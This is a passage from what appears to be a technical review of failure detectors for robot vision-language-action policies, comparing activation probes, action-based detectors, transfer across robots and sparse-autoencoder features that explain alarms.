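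VLA-TuG's results on unseen tasks are better evidence that a probe can learn more than which tasks are difficult. Its early-detection area averaged 42 on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, while a detector with equal rates of early detection and false alarms would score 20. The probe may still rely on signs visible in the images, such as a gripper approaching at a bad angle.

A fair test of whether the policy has information about its own failure would compare successful and failed attempts at the same task at the same step, and check whether the policy's later layers predict the outcome better than the camera images do. Even if the later layers did predict it better, the policy might not use that information.

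An operator may not care whether a useful warning is based on the scene or on the policy's plans. The difference matters more when the robot moves to a new kitchen, because a probe that has learned which familiar scenes end in failure may predict poorly there.

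## Testing the detector on new tasks, scenes and robots

A robot in a new kitchen may face new objects, instructions and lighting all at once. If its failure detector stops working, researchers can't tell which change was responsible, so they try to change one thing at a time. The easiest tests keep the same policy and robot and change only the task. In the hardest, researchers apply a detector trained on one policy in simulation to a different policy on a physical arm.

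### New tasks, combinations and skills

Podolinsky and colleagues graded how unfamiliar a task is, using 218 tasks from LIBERO-X. Each task has a skill, such as stacking objects or pushing a button, and a *signature*, which combines the skill with the kind of object, the spatial relation, a landmark and the task's length. If the training tasks included putting a bowl in a drainer and putting a cup on a shelf, putting a bowl on a shelf would be a new signature made of familiar parts, while pushing a button would require a new skill.

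The new-task split holds out 43 individual tasks, whose skills and signatures can still occur in training. The new-signature split holds out 56 tasks, including every task with a given signature. The new-skill split removes one of eight skills from training, and the researchers repeated the test for each skill. They also tested a physical Kinova arm on eight tasks, holding out one at a time.

They scored the detectors by the early-detection area from their timing tests, where 100 is perfect and 20 means that a detector catches failures in time as often as it interrupts successes. Early alarms from a detector that scores near 20 carry almost no information. Scores can fall below 20 because an alarm on a failed attempt counts only if it comes by the onset, while an alarm at any point in a successful attempt counts as false.

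Each cell below gives the score on held-out tasks, followed in brackets by the score on new rollouts of tasks used in training.

| Detector | New tasks | New signatures | New skills | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 40.2 (67.9) | 47.0 (67.0) | 39.0 (67.8) | 25.8 (47.6) |
| SAFE, LSTM | 40.4 (64.6) | 41.2 (64.7) | 30.1 (62.5) | 25.1 (44.5) |
| SAFE, MLP | 42.3 (59.3) | 46.2 (53.7) | 23.5 (56.8) | 20.2 (40.1) |
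| Mahalanobis distance | 30.6 (69.6) | 22.3 (64.4) | 15.9 (71.2) | 19.6 (43.0) |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.5 (70.5) | 19.7 (65.4) | 19.0 (68.5) | 8.3 (45.1) |
| STAC | 28.0 (21.0) | 28.7 (25.6) | 21.5 (24.6) | – |

The Mahalanobis distance has the highest score on seen skills but the lowest score in the table on unseen skills, so a team that compared detectors only on familiar tasks might well choose one that does poorly on new ones. The version tested here checks whether an activation is closer to recorded failures or to recorded successes. Activations from a skill missing from the recordings are probably far from both groups, so the difference between the two distances is a weak predictor of failure.

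VLA-TuG leads SAFE's LSTM by 9 points on new skills, but the evidence for its advantage is modest. The standard deviation across the eight skills was 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for the LSTM. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG with SAFE's labelling, its score on new skills fell to 21.6. SAFE's LSTM scored 30.1 with the same labelling, so other details of training can matter about as much as the difference between the two finished detectors.

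VLA-TuG and SAFE's MLP both did better on new signatures than on new tasks, although new signatures are meant to be a larger change and therefore harder. Each split has one fixed set of unseen tasks, so the score depends partly on which tasks happened to be in it.

On the physical robot, the best two detectors scored only 5 to 6 points above 20. VLA-TuG's lead of 0.7 points is negligible next to standard deviations of 11.6 and 18.8. These tests were also easier than a real deployment in one respect, because the policy, GR00T N1.7, had trained on demonstrations of all eight tasks. The held-out task was therefore new only to the detector. A robot given an instruction its policy never trained on may fail in ways that such tests don't include.

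VLA-TuG's predictions of the kind of failure also get worse. On new skills, its first guess at the time of the alarm was right 20.3% of the time, averaged over the kinds of failure, compared with 14.3% for always naming the most common kind. Its top three guesses included the right kind 56.3% of the time, compared with 39.0%. On the held-out physical tasks, the first guess was right 21.7% of the time, compared with 20.0% for always naming the most common kind. An operator could use the three guesses to prepare for the most dangerous possibility, but the first guess alone is wrong too often to be a good basis for choosing a repair.

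### New visual conditions

Mahato and Ren kept OpenVLA's tasks and starting positions the same and changed only the camera image, by covering part of it with a black rectangle, shifting the whole image, or changing the strength of its colours. They trained two probes on rollouts with the rectangle and applied them to the other conditions without retraining.

One was the logistic probe whose AUROC fell from 0.972 with the rectangle to 0.689 with the shifted picture. The other, a much simpler probe, subtracts the average activation of successful episodes from that of failed ones and measures how far each new activation lies in the resulting direction. Its AUROC was 0.654 with the rectangle and 0.635 with the shifted picture, so the logistic probe's lead shrank from 0.32 to 0.05. When the test also included successful episodes, the simpler probe was slightly ahead, with 0.731 against 0.725.

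Most of the logistic probe's strong performance therefore seems to have been specific to the rectangle or to the recordings it trained on. Its performance on the new tests was still above chance, so the probe didn't only recognise a black rectangle. Mahato and Ren point out that it could be responding to poor images in general or to how far the task has progressed.

The test with altered colours doesn't show whether the detector can still predict failures, because OpenVLA succeeded in all 100 episodes. With normal images, it failed in 43 of 100. Changing the colours is unlikely to have prevented all those failures, so the altered-colour episodes may have been recorded or scored incorrectly.

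*VLA-Scope* describes a broader test with seven kinds of change: background, camera, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout, and the robot's starting position. The researchers recorded 1,400 altered rollouts on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, of which 649 failed, and held out one task at a time. After 60 actions, their detector had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than a version of SAFE's MLP retrained on the same rollouts.

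This test used a new task but no new kinds of visual change, because the training rollouts included all seven. Mahato and Ren's results suggest that an unfamiliar kind of change would be harder for the detector. The 0.85 also doesn't account for a separate classifier that, in use, first decides whether the scene differs from normal. The failure detector runs only if the classifier finds a difference. The classifier missed 39% of the altered layouts and 27.5% of the lighting changes, so the detector would not run on those attempts, and some of them would fail.

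### Why a probe doesn't fit another policy

SAFE trains a separate detector for each policy and each robot, and doesn't claim that a detector trained on one robot works on another.

A probe trained on one policy often can't run on another. It has one weight for each number in the activation, so a probe trained on OpenVLA's vectors of 4,096 numbers can't process a vector of 1,024 numbers from π0.5's action expert. Equal sizes don't solve the problem, because each network learns to arrange information differently. The 17th number might rise in one policy when the gripper closes and in another when the arm turns.

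In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around the difference in activation size with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses an activation to a few numbers and the other reconstructs the activation from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the compressed numbers in a standard range. The researchers trained one autoencoder for each combination of policy and environment and compressed every activation to seven numbers, so a detector trained on one policy can accept compressed activations from any other.

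The autoencoders need no failure labels, but they need recordings from the new robot, and in these experiments those recordings included the test rollouts. The method also makes only the size and range comparable. The training doesn't force the third number to mean the same thing for both policies, so it isn't obvious why a detector should still work on the new robot.

The table shows how SAFE's detector performed on three transfers. The last column shows results for Tri-Info, the researchers' own detector. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the balanced accuracy. ACT is a smaller policy, here trained to put a cup on a plate, and ALOHA is the physical robot platform.

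| Trained on → tested on | SAFE, original activations | SAFE, seven numbers | Tri-Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 in LIBERO → π0.5 in LIBERO | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| π0.5 in LIBERO → π0.5 on ALOHA | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
| π0.5 in LIBERO → ACT on ALOHA | can't run | 0.79 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.82 |

In the transfer from simulated LIBERO to a real ALOHA arm with the same type of policy, compression raised SAFE's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.86. The activations were the same size in both settings, so the original detector could run without compression, but it ranked the rollouts poorly. The test had 26 successes and 34 failures, which gives the two AUROCs standard errors of roughly 0.07 and 0.05, so the choice of rollouts alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

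Compression doesn't always help, though. On the same move, the AUROC of FIPER, the detector that combines novelty with disagreement, fell from 0.91 to 0.51. FAIL-Detect's fell from 0.32 to 0.24, so it usually gave successful attempts higher scores than failed ones.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

On that move, SAFE's balanced accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.53, even though its AUROC rose. An alarm that always goes off or never goes off has a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so SAFE was nearly useless as a working alarm despite its better ranking.

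This can happen because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm depends on their size. Suppose that in simulation, the highest score in a rollout is between 0.1 and 0.4 for successes and between 0.6 and 0.9 for failures, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Suppose also that unfamiliar images on the real arm raise all the scores, to between 0.55 and 0.70 for successes and between 0.80 and 0.95 for failures. Every failure still scores higher than every success, so the AUROC is 1, but every rollout crosses 0.5 and the robot stops each time. If the scores fell instead, the alarm might never go off.

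Yang and colleagues attribute the compressed SAFE detector's low accuracy to such a change in level. The effect is even clearer for FIPER with its original inputs, which has an AUROC of 0.91 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the same move.

A bad threshold is much easier to fix than a bad ranking. The experiments used a threshold from the original policy and no labelled attempts from the new robot. A team that can record successes on the new robot can use them to set a new threshold, and max-conformal needs only nine for a 10% false-positive limit. The new threshold would limit false alarms, and with a ranking as good as 0.86 or 0.91 it should also catch a useful share of failures. It would not make a detector useful if the detector ranks attempts no better than chance.

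### Replacing activations with a few general signals

Tri-Info avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates by turning the activations into three quantities that mean the same thing for any policy. It computes them from the compressed activations over a window of recent steps.

The first quantity is the entropy of the actions, which measures how varied they are. The second is the *mutual information* between successive actions,

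I(A_t; A_{t+1}) = H(A_{t+1}) − H(A_{t+1} | A_t),

where H is entropy. It measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the next. If a robot uses four movements equally often, the entropy is log 4 = 1.39. If each movement also determines the next one, the mutual information is 1.39 too, but if the next movement is random, it is 0. The third quantity is the mutual information between an action and the change in what the robot senses, which is high when different actions go with different changes.

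Yang and colleagues examined 20 failures of each of three kinds and found that, on average, each kind changed these quantities differently. When the robot froze, its actions became less varied and the entropy dropped. When it wandered erratically, the entropy rose but successive actions no longer predicted each other. When it carried on as if it were holding an object it had never grasped, its actions stopped matching changes in the scene.

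A small recurrent network processes each quantity over time, and Tri-Info averages the three resulting failure probabilities. On familiar policies, Tri-Info isn't clearly better than SAFE. Its balanced accuracy averages 0.83 against SAFE's 0.82, but its AUROC is 0.82 against SAFE's 0.91. It does better than SAFE when the policy or robot changes.

Using more signals made the transfer worse. Yang and colleagues began with eight signals and chose three. A detector that used all eight had an average balanced accuracy of 0.74 on two of the moves, compared with 0.87 for the chosen three. They think the other five fit patterns particular to the original policy.

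Some of the balanced accuracies may be too high. When testing transfer from π0 to π0.5, the researchers also passed STAC's consistency score through the same kind of recurrent network, and report an AUROC of 0.52 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80. With a single fixed threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.80 would imply an AUROC of at least 0.60, so the two figures can't be measures of the same thing. For the AUROC, the researchers cut all rollouts to the same length. The balanced accuracy uses a threshold that changes over time and averages results from early in the rollout to its end. Failed LIBERO rollouts last longer, so elapsed time may have raised the balanced accuracy.

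Yang and colleagues also tested whether their method needs activations by replacing them with the executed movements and the robot's joint positions, which anyone can record without access to the network. Balanced accuracy stayed at 0.88 on familiar policies but fell in two of the transfer tests, from 0.91 to 0.86 between the two simulated policies and from 0.82 to 0.73 between simulation and the physical arm. This suggests that activations help most when the policy or robot changes. However, the comparison slightly favours activations, because the version that used them also had an autoencoder fitted to recordings from the new robot.

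### The case for reading only the actions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that a detector doesn't need activations, because the planned movements contain enough information. They say internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, so a small probe learns too much about its training scenes.

ActProbe calculates two numbers from each action chunk. One is the average squared difference between the current plan and the previous one where they overlap. The other is the size of the planned movements, which tends to grow when the robot makes large corrections. A small LSTM receives both numbers and the share of the time limit that has passed. It starts from a numerical summary of the written instruction, so it can treat a large movement as normal for one task and suspicious for another.

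ActProbe was compared with SAFE's detectors using the highest score each gave in the first quarter of a rollout. On unseen tasks in four combinations of policy and simulator, ActProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, while that of SAFE's MLP ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. ActProbe led by 0.09 on average. Results were closer on seen tasks, where SAFE's detectors did better in two of five settings.

ActProbe also transferred between kinds of task in RoboCasa, a simulator of household work. After training on all the available pick-and-place tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.86 on held-out tasks from five categories, including opening things and turning appliances on or off. The written instruction contributes to such results. A detector trained on tasks that involve opening something scored 0.83 with the correct instruction, 0.71 with no instruction, and 0.49 with an instruction from another category.

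To test ActProbe on a different policy, Huang and colleagues trained it on GR00T and applied it to π0.5 in the same simulator. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six task categories, which is above chance but well below what it achieved on the policy it was trained on.

The results on a physical robot are much less encouraging. ActProbe was trained on GR00T with a simulated Franka arm, then tested on recordings of a Unitree humanoid robot, also controlled by GR00T. It gave the right verdict in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 5 of 12 attempts to pick up a milk carton. SAFE's MLP got 2 and 3 right, and STAC's single-sample version got 0 and 1. On each task, at least one of two fixed strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would be right in 6 or more of the 12 attempts. These results show no useful transfer to a new robot.

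### Why two papers disagree about ActProbe

Podolinsky and colleagues trained ActProbe with the procedure from its published code and got very different results. ActProbe's early-detection area was 22.7 on new LIBERO-X tasks, 13.9 on new signatures and 13.6 on new skills. VLA-TuG and both SAFE detectors scored higher in all three cases.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two papers measure early detection. Huang and colleagues' measure covers the first quarter of each rollout. If a successful attempt takes 12 calls and a failed one takes 28, the measure includes the first 3 calls of the success and the first 7 of the failure. ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input and is trained with every step of a failed rollout labelled as failing. Where rollouts stop on success, it can therefore learn to raise its score as time passes. Failed attempts would then get higher scores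 simply because the measure includes more of their steps.

ActProbe's results over whole rollouts fit this explanation. Its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 for OpenVLA on LIBERO and GR00T on RoboCasa, on both seen and unseen tasks. It would be surprising for a detector with three inputs per step to predict failure this well on tasks it never trained on, unless it relied on how long the rollout had run.

A timer scores badly on Podolinsky and colleagues' measure because it raises false alarms late in slow successes, while its late alarms on failures don't count because the mistake has already happened. This could explain why, even on familiar tasks, ActProbe scored only 12.6 in the new-task split and 11.9 in the new-signature split.

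Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. SAFE's detectors train on the same kind of labels and scored 54 to 65 on the same familiar tasks. The kind of failure may also matter. In 37% of GR00T's LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object. An arm that moves smoothly to the wrong cup has consistent plans and movements of normal size, so neither of ActProbe's two signals reveals the mistake. A probe on the backbone at least has information about both the picture and the instruction. In the same paper's LIBERO-10 tests, at most 2% of failures involved the wrong object, and ActProbe did better, with 27 to 39.

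It was also trained on less data. The LIBERO-X recordings contain ten rollouts per task, and only 65% of those from seen tasks went into training. Huang and colleagues collected up to 50 per task and report that ActProbe kept improving as they increased the number to 200.

A fair test would remove elapsed time from ActProbe's inputs, cut all rollouts to the same length and compare the alarms with the marked start of each failure. Until someone does that, the evidence for ActProbe's lead on unseen tasks is weak. Its approach is still useful to teams that can't access a policy's activations.

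Teams with access to the activations can combine them with data on the robot's movements. In the *VLA-Scope* tests, a detector that used the movements and the predicted kind of visual change had an AUROC of 0.79 after 60 actions. Adding the activations raised it to 0.85, higher than the AUROC of ActProbe retrained on the same rollouts.

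## Finding out which internal features raise the alarm

When a failure score crosses its threshold, the robot can stop, try again or call a person, but the score alone is not enough to choose among these options. Suppose two attempts both reach 0.9. In one, the gripper has closed beside a cup, and a second try may well work. In the other, the arm is carrying the wrong cup, and a second try would probably repeat the mistake.

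### Predicting the kind of failure

VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, which could help with this choice. Podolinsky and colleagues trained this output on labels that Gemini assigned from video, and they gave rare types extra weight.

On the physical robot, the first guess did 171% better in relative terms than always naming the most common kind when the tasks came from the training set. On unseen tasks, it did only 8% better.

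It is more cautious for the robot to respond to the most dangerous of the three likeliest kinds of failure. But if only five kinds occur, three different random guesses include the right one 60% of the time. And if a dangerous kind is among the three likeliest at most alarms, the robot will make its strictest response at most alarms.

The output is also limited to a fixed list of labels, so a new kind of failure gets an existing label. A label such as "grasping failure" describes the result, but not what went wrong inside the policy. Finding that out requires analyzing the activations in more detail.

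### Splitting an activation into features

Ahmed and colleagues call their method for this MIND. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, like the failure predictor that Rogers and colleagues built, and the learned directions go by the name of *features*. The first of the autoencoder's two networks, the encoder, turns an activation x into one number per feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

W_enc and b_enc are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature i also has a direction u_i of length one and a scale γ_i, which together give its strength α_i = γ_i f_i(x). The second network, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

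x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i α_i u_i.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation, and the second is a penalty on each active feature, proportional to its strength. If λ is 0.1, activating one more feature at strength 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.05. Most features therefore stay at zero for any given activation. Some other autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, often 64 of them.

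Training uses no labels, so the features have no names at first. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy dictionary of six features, shown as a robot arm lowers towards a bowl.

| Feature | Name | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| 2 | Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| 4 | Bowl grasped | 0 |
| 5 | Bowl lifted | 0 |
| 6 | Arm going down next | 0.5 |

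Feature 3 is on while feature 2 is still off, which is the sign of a gripper that closes too early.

The dictionary for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, four times as many as the activation has coordinates. About 50 are active at each token. On LIBERO-Spatial, the activations rebuilt from these features miss 22% of the variance when the robot starts from new positions, so the active features leave out a good part of what the layer contains.

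### Naming features by a fixed rule

In earlier work, a person usually looked at the moments when a feature was strongest and wrote down what those moments had in common. Ahmed and colleagues instead chose a list of concepts in advance. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next movement, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true.

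A feature is named after a concept if it fires at least 50 times, with a precision of at least 90% and a recall of at least 5%. *Precision* is the share of the feature's firings at which the concept is true, and *recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires. For example, suppose the concept is "the gripper closes next", which is true at 1,000 moments. A feature that fires 200 times, including at 190 of those moments, has a precision of 95% and a recall of 19%. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall.

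The researchers then test whether each name meets the same limits on attempts that played no part in choosing it. The feature must fire in at least five of these attempts, with no more than half of its firings in any one attempt. On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features named for coming movements and 13 to 28 named for states passed in each suite when the robot started from new positions. No names passed when the same rule was applied to the network's individual neurons or to a copy of OpenVLA with untrained weights. On π0.5 in LIBERO, the dictionaries covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single coordinates of the activation.

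High precision makes an active feature informative, but an inactive one is hard to interpret because the recall limit is low. A feature with 5% recall is inactive 95% of the time when its concept is true. MIND's explanations nevertheless treat a concept as unrepresented by the policy if its feature never activated. On the physical robot, ordinary probes trained with labels detected every concept in π0.5's activations, including those with no named feature in the dictionary, so a missing feature may reflect a gap in the dictionary.

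### An alarm that splits into named parts

MIND's alarm uses five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on now, the share of frames in which it was on over three windows of different lengths, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A linear model multiplies each number z_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results. The difference between the current score s and the average score s̄ in successful attempts is then

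s − s̄ = Σ_j w_j (z_j − z̄_j),

where z̄_j is the average of z_j in successful attempts. Here is an invented example.

| Number | Now | Usual | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl grasped, share of last 64 frames | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | +2.0 |
| Gripper closing next, share of last 16 frames | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Arm going down next, switching rate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Arm approaching the bowl, share of last 16 frames | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.1 |

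The contributions add up to 3.0, exactly the amount by which the score exceeds its usual value. The missing grasp accounts for two-thirds of the rise.

The split is mathematically exact, but it explains the alarm and may not explain the failure. If "bowl grasped" and "bowl lifted" nearly always occur together, training can put the weight on either one, and the explanation will highlight whichever concept received it. To check for this, Ahmed and colleagues refitted the alarm 20 times on resampled data. The concept that had contributed most stayed among the top three in a median of 90–95% of the refits.

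In one real OpenVLA failure, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The feature for closing the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and one for moving forward contributed 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from a group of features that are active in every ordinary frame but had become less active. This kind of contribution shows that something is unusual but doesn't identify a particular concept.

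### What the named features add to detection

Ahmed and colleagues compared their alarm with a similar one that uses the full activation. The table gives each alarm's AUROC and, in brackets, the share of successful attempts it interrupted. The last column shows the best of several more complex versions that also use the named features.

| Test | Full activation | Named features | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
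| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) | 0.93 (9%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.97 (2%) |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) | – |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) | 0.84 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) | 0.70 (13%) |

In simulation, the named features do about as well as the full activation. Using them lowered π0.5's false alarms from 6% to 3%, but the test had only 88 successful attempts, so the difference is about two attempts. The result is still useful because it shows that every unnamed feature can be discarded with little or no loss of accuracy.

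The physical tests are too small to support firm conclusions. The 95% interval for the named features runs from 0.44 to 0.95 on the pot task and from 0.33 to 0.86 on the cups. The scores of 0.84 and 0.70 come from two different versions. The researchers had specified several versions in advance, and each of these two was the best on its own task. Choosing the best version after seeing the results inflates its score. The version that did best on OpenVLA scored only 0.68 and 0.43 on the robot.

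The most accurate versions are harder to explain. The π0.5 result in LIBERO comes from a decision-tree model, which combines yes-or-no questions about the features, so the exact split into contributions doesn't apply. The best OpenVLA version takes the highest of three scores, one of them from a tree. A team that wants the exact split has to use the linear score, which on OpenVLA lowers the result from 0.93 to 0.89 on LIBERO-Object and from 0.97 to 0.92 on LIBERO-Goal.

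### Turning the features into a diagnosis

Ahmed and colleagues produce a readable explanation by giving a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a text record of the alarm. The record lists when each concept was on, what a successful attempt would have shown by then, and which concepts contributed most. The model receives no camera images and may mention only the listed concepts.

The resulting notes mostly match the record. When the researchers asked the model about the grasp, hold, placing and motion, 85–89% of its answers on OpenVLA agreed with the record. But judged against the simulator, the model picked the right category of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record picked it in 16. On π0.5, the model was right for 33% of the detected failures and the rule for 36%.

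Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that separate one type of failure from another, so better writing won't fix the diagnosis. On the physical robot, the model most often mixed up a lid that the hand never grasped and a lid that it grasped but didn't place. Features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the hand had never held it. The model was right in three of the eight pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could score. On the cup task it was right in four of ten, but it recognised at most two of the eight successful attempts as normal.

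An engineer can still use the contributions to decide which recordings to watch first, but a recovery program that based its response on these diagnoses would pick the wrong one more than half the time.

### Testing whether the policy acts through a feature

A feature that fires whenever the gripper is about to close may have no effect on the gripper. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether features affect movement by *clamping*, which means holding one feature at a fixed strength while the robot works. They set the feature to 1.5 times the highest value it had reached in training and measured how often the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for.

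In OpenVLA, clamping had a strong effect for 12 of the 14 movement features tested. The share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Eleven of the 12 features shifted the arm by 5 to 22 centimetres within 20 steps, and the other turned the hand. Clamping unrelated features or random directions in activation space raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points. The two features with weaker effects were both for downward movements. Clamping one of them raised the share only from 35% to 54%, but clamping all the features with the same name together raised it to 100%.

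On π0.5, clamping either of two features moved the arm in the direction opposite to the one the feature was associated with. Clamping a feature labelled as movement along +x, one of the arm's horizontal directions, cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were clamped. The other feature was associated with −x, but too imprecisely to be labelled that way. Clamping it raised the share of +x steps to 100%, and the robot failed every attempt at the task.

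The researchers traced the reversal by calculating how the action changes when the activation moves slightly in each direction. Every feature they tested that predicted a movement pointed somewhat against the activation change that would cause it. Probes trained with labels did too, so the autoencoder didn't cause the reversal. An accurate sign of something can also counteract it, as when hard braking indicates that a car is going fast but slows it down. Nobody has shown that something similar happens inside π0.5.

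The reversal does not matter for a monitor, because the feature's name still predicts the movement. But anyone who changes a feature to correct the arm may move it in the wrong direction if they rely on the name alone.

Clamping shows that a feature can control a movement, but not that it caused a particular failure. The test holds the feature above its normal range at every step, whereas during a real failure the feature may be weakly active for half a second. The researchers also clamped only features for upcoming movements, so features such as "bowl grasped", which matter most in many explanations, have not been tested this way.

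### The dispute over memorised features

Named features are useful in a new setting only if they keep their meaning there. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found some features for general movements and objects, but most were memorised, meaning that they fired only in a narrow set of attempts or scenes. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary of the results, at most one feature in ten was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were.

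Ahmed and colleagues blame the method used by Swann and colleagues, who averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before fitting the autoencoder. MIND instead encodes each token separately with one shared dictionary. The explanation is plausible because OpenVLA's sequence has roughly 280 tokens, so a signal of strength 5 at the single token that sets the gripper shrinks to about 0.02 in the average. A signal that appears in many image patches, such as the look of a particular table, shrinks much less.

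Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested what information is lost by averaging activations. They replaced π0.5's activations with the output of an autoencoder while the robot worked. With an autoencoder trained on the average of the 50 movement tokens, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder accounted for over 95% of the variance. According to Grant and colleagues, the average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The effect depends on the policy, since SmolVLA, a much smaller model, worked equally well with or without averaging.

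The experiment shows that averaging removes information π0.5 needs, but not that the remaining features are memorised, so it supports only half of the case against Swann and colleagues' method. A direct test would fit one autoencoder to averaged activations and another to separate tokens, then apply the same naming rule to both. MIND's published ablations don't include that comparison.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. In each OpenVLA suite, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features, or about one in 280, kept their names when tested from new starting positions. Some of the unnamed features may also follow general concepts that weren't on the list. But even a dictionary of mostly memorised features can contain the few dozen general ones that a monitor needs.

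Another count suggests that the share of memorised features depends heavily on whether they are features for the current observation or for actions. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) sorted the features of seven policies with a classifier trained on a hand-checked sample. In π0.5, it labelled 64.1% of the observation features as memorised, but only 44.4% of the action features. In X-VLA, the figures were 99.4% and 36.5%. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

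Features that carry information about later states or movements made up at most 1.2% of all features in the three VLA models, compared with 53.2% of the features for imagined future frames in LingBot-VA, a model that predicts upcoming images before it acts. This may partly explain why early warnings from VLA models are weak, but nobody has tested the connection.

A feature can also seem general because the objects barely move between attempts. If the bowl is always in the same place, a feature for "bowl" and a feature for "that corner of the table" activate together. Grant and colleagues argue that policies do store locations. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into the action expert while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task.

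That number is less striking than it looks, because the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every movement token. This leaves the network almost no computation in which to use the new scene, so replaying those activations is close to replaying the movements. Some of MIND's features also pass a check for whether they merely track a patch's position in the picture. A feature for the basket in π0.5's image patches had a precision of 92%, compared with 9% for a guess based on position.

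Swann and colleagues report that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger datasets favour general features. A team that fine-tunes a policy on 50 demonstrations of its own task should therefore expect fewer usable features than the published dictionaries contain, and should check afterwards that the feature names still fit.

### Starting from events or outcomes

MIND can only find concepts that someone put on the list. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the robot's movements instead. Its program reduces the hand's path to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to it. These points tend to mark moments such as reaching an object or turning towards a shelf. The program groups similar moments within a task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the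 elapsed time, and keeps groups that occur in at least half of the rollouts. It then ranks every feature by whether its strength spikes, rises or falls at those moments.

This removes the need to label features manually, but the program identifies events only from the path of the robot's hand. That is a serious gap for failure detection, because if an object slips out of the gripper and the arm carries on as planned, the path doesn't change and the program finds no event.

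Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by changing single features during rollouts. On OpenVLA, changing features linked to events measurably reduced success. Similar changes in π0.5's backbone had little effect. In π0.5's action expert, changing almost any highly ranked feature led to failure, whether the features were ranked by events or just by average strength, so ranking by events didn't help identify the important features there.

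They also found that an autoencoder can reproduce activations almost perfectly and still lose information the policy needs. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the rebuilt activations explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero when the policy used them. OpenVLA picks its movements from fixed bins, so small errors can make it choose the wrong ones until the arm stalls. With rebuilt activations, π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer they tested. A monitor doesn't replace the policy's activations, so it can't cause such failures, but on OpenVLA its features may miss details that determine how the arm moves.

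Rogers and colleagues looked for features that go with success or failure, rather than with concepts or events. For each feature in their OpenVLA autoencoder, they took the 30 rollouts in which it activated most strongly over any 40 steps. The robot failed in 29 of the 30 rollouts for feature 480 and succeeded in 28 of the 30 for feature 1578.

Both results have a fairly simple explanation. Feature 480 rises and stays high while the robot is almost motionless near its target, often a moka pot, so it mostly detects an arm that is already stuck. The moka pots may also contribute to the feature's link with failure, since OpenVLA rarely managed to put two of them on the stove. But the top 30 rollouts came from four tasks, so that task can't account for all of them. Feature 1578 is strong while the arm carries a grasped object towards the basket. By then the grasp is complete, so success is likely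 whatever the feature does inside the policy.

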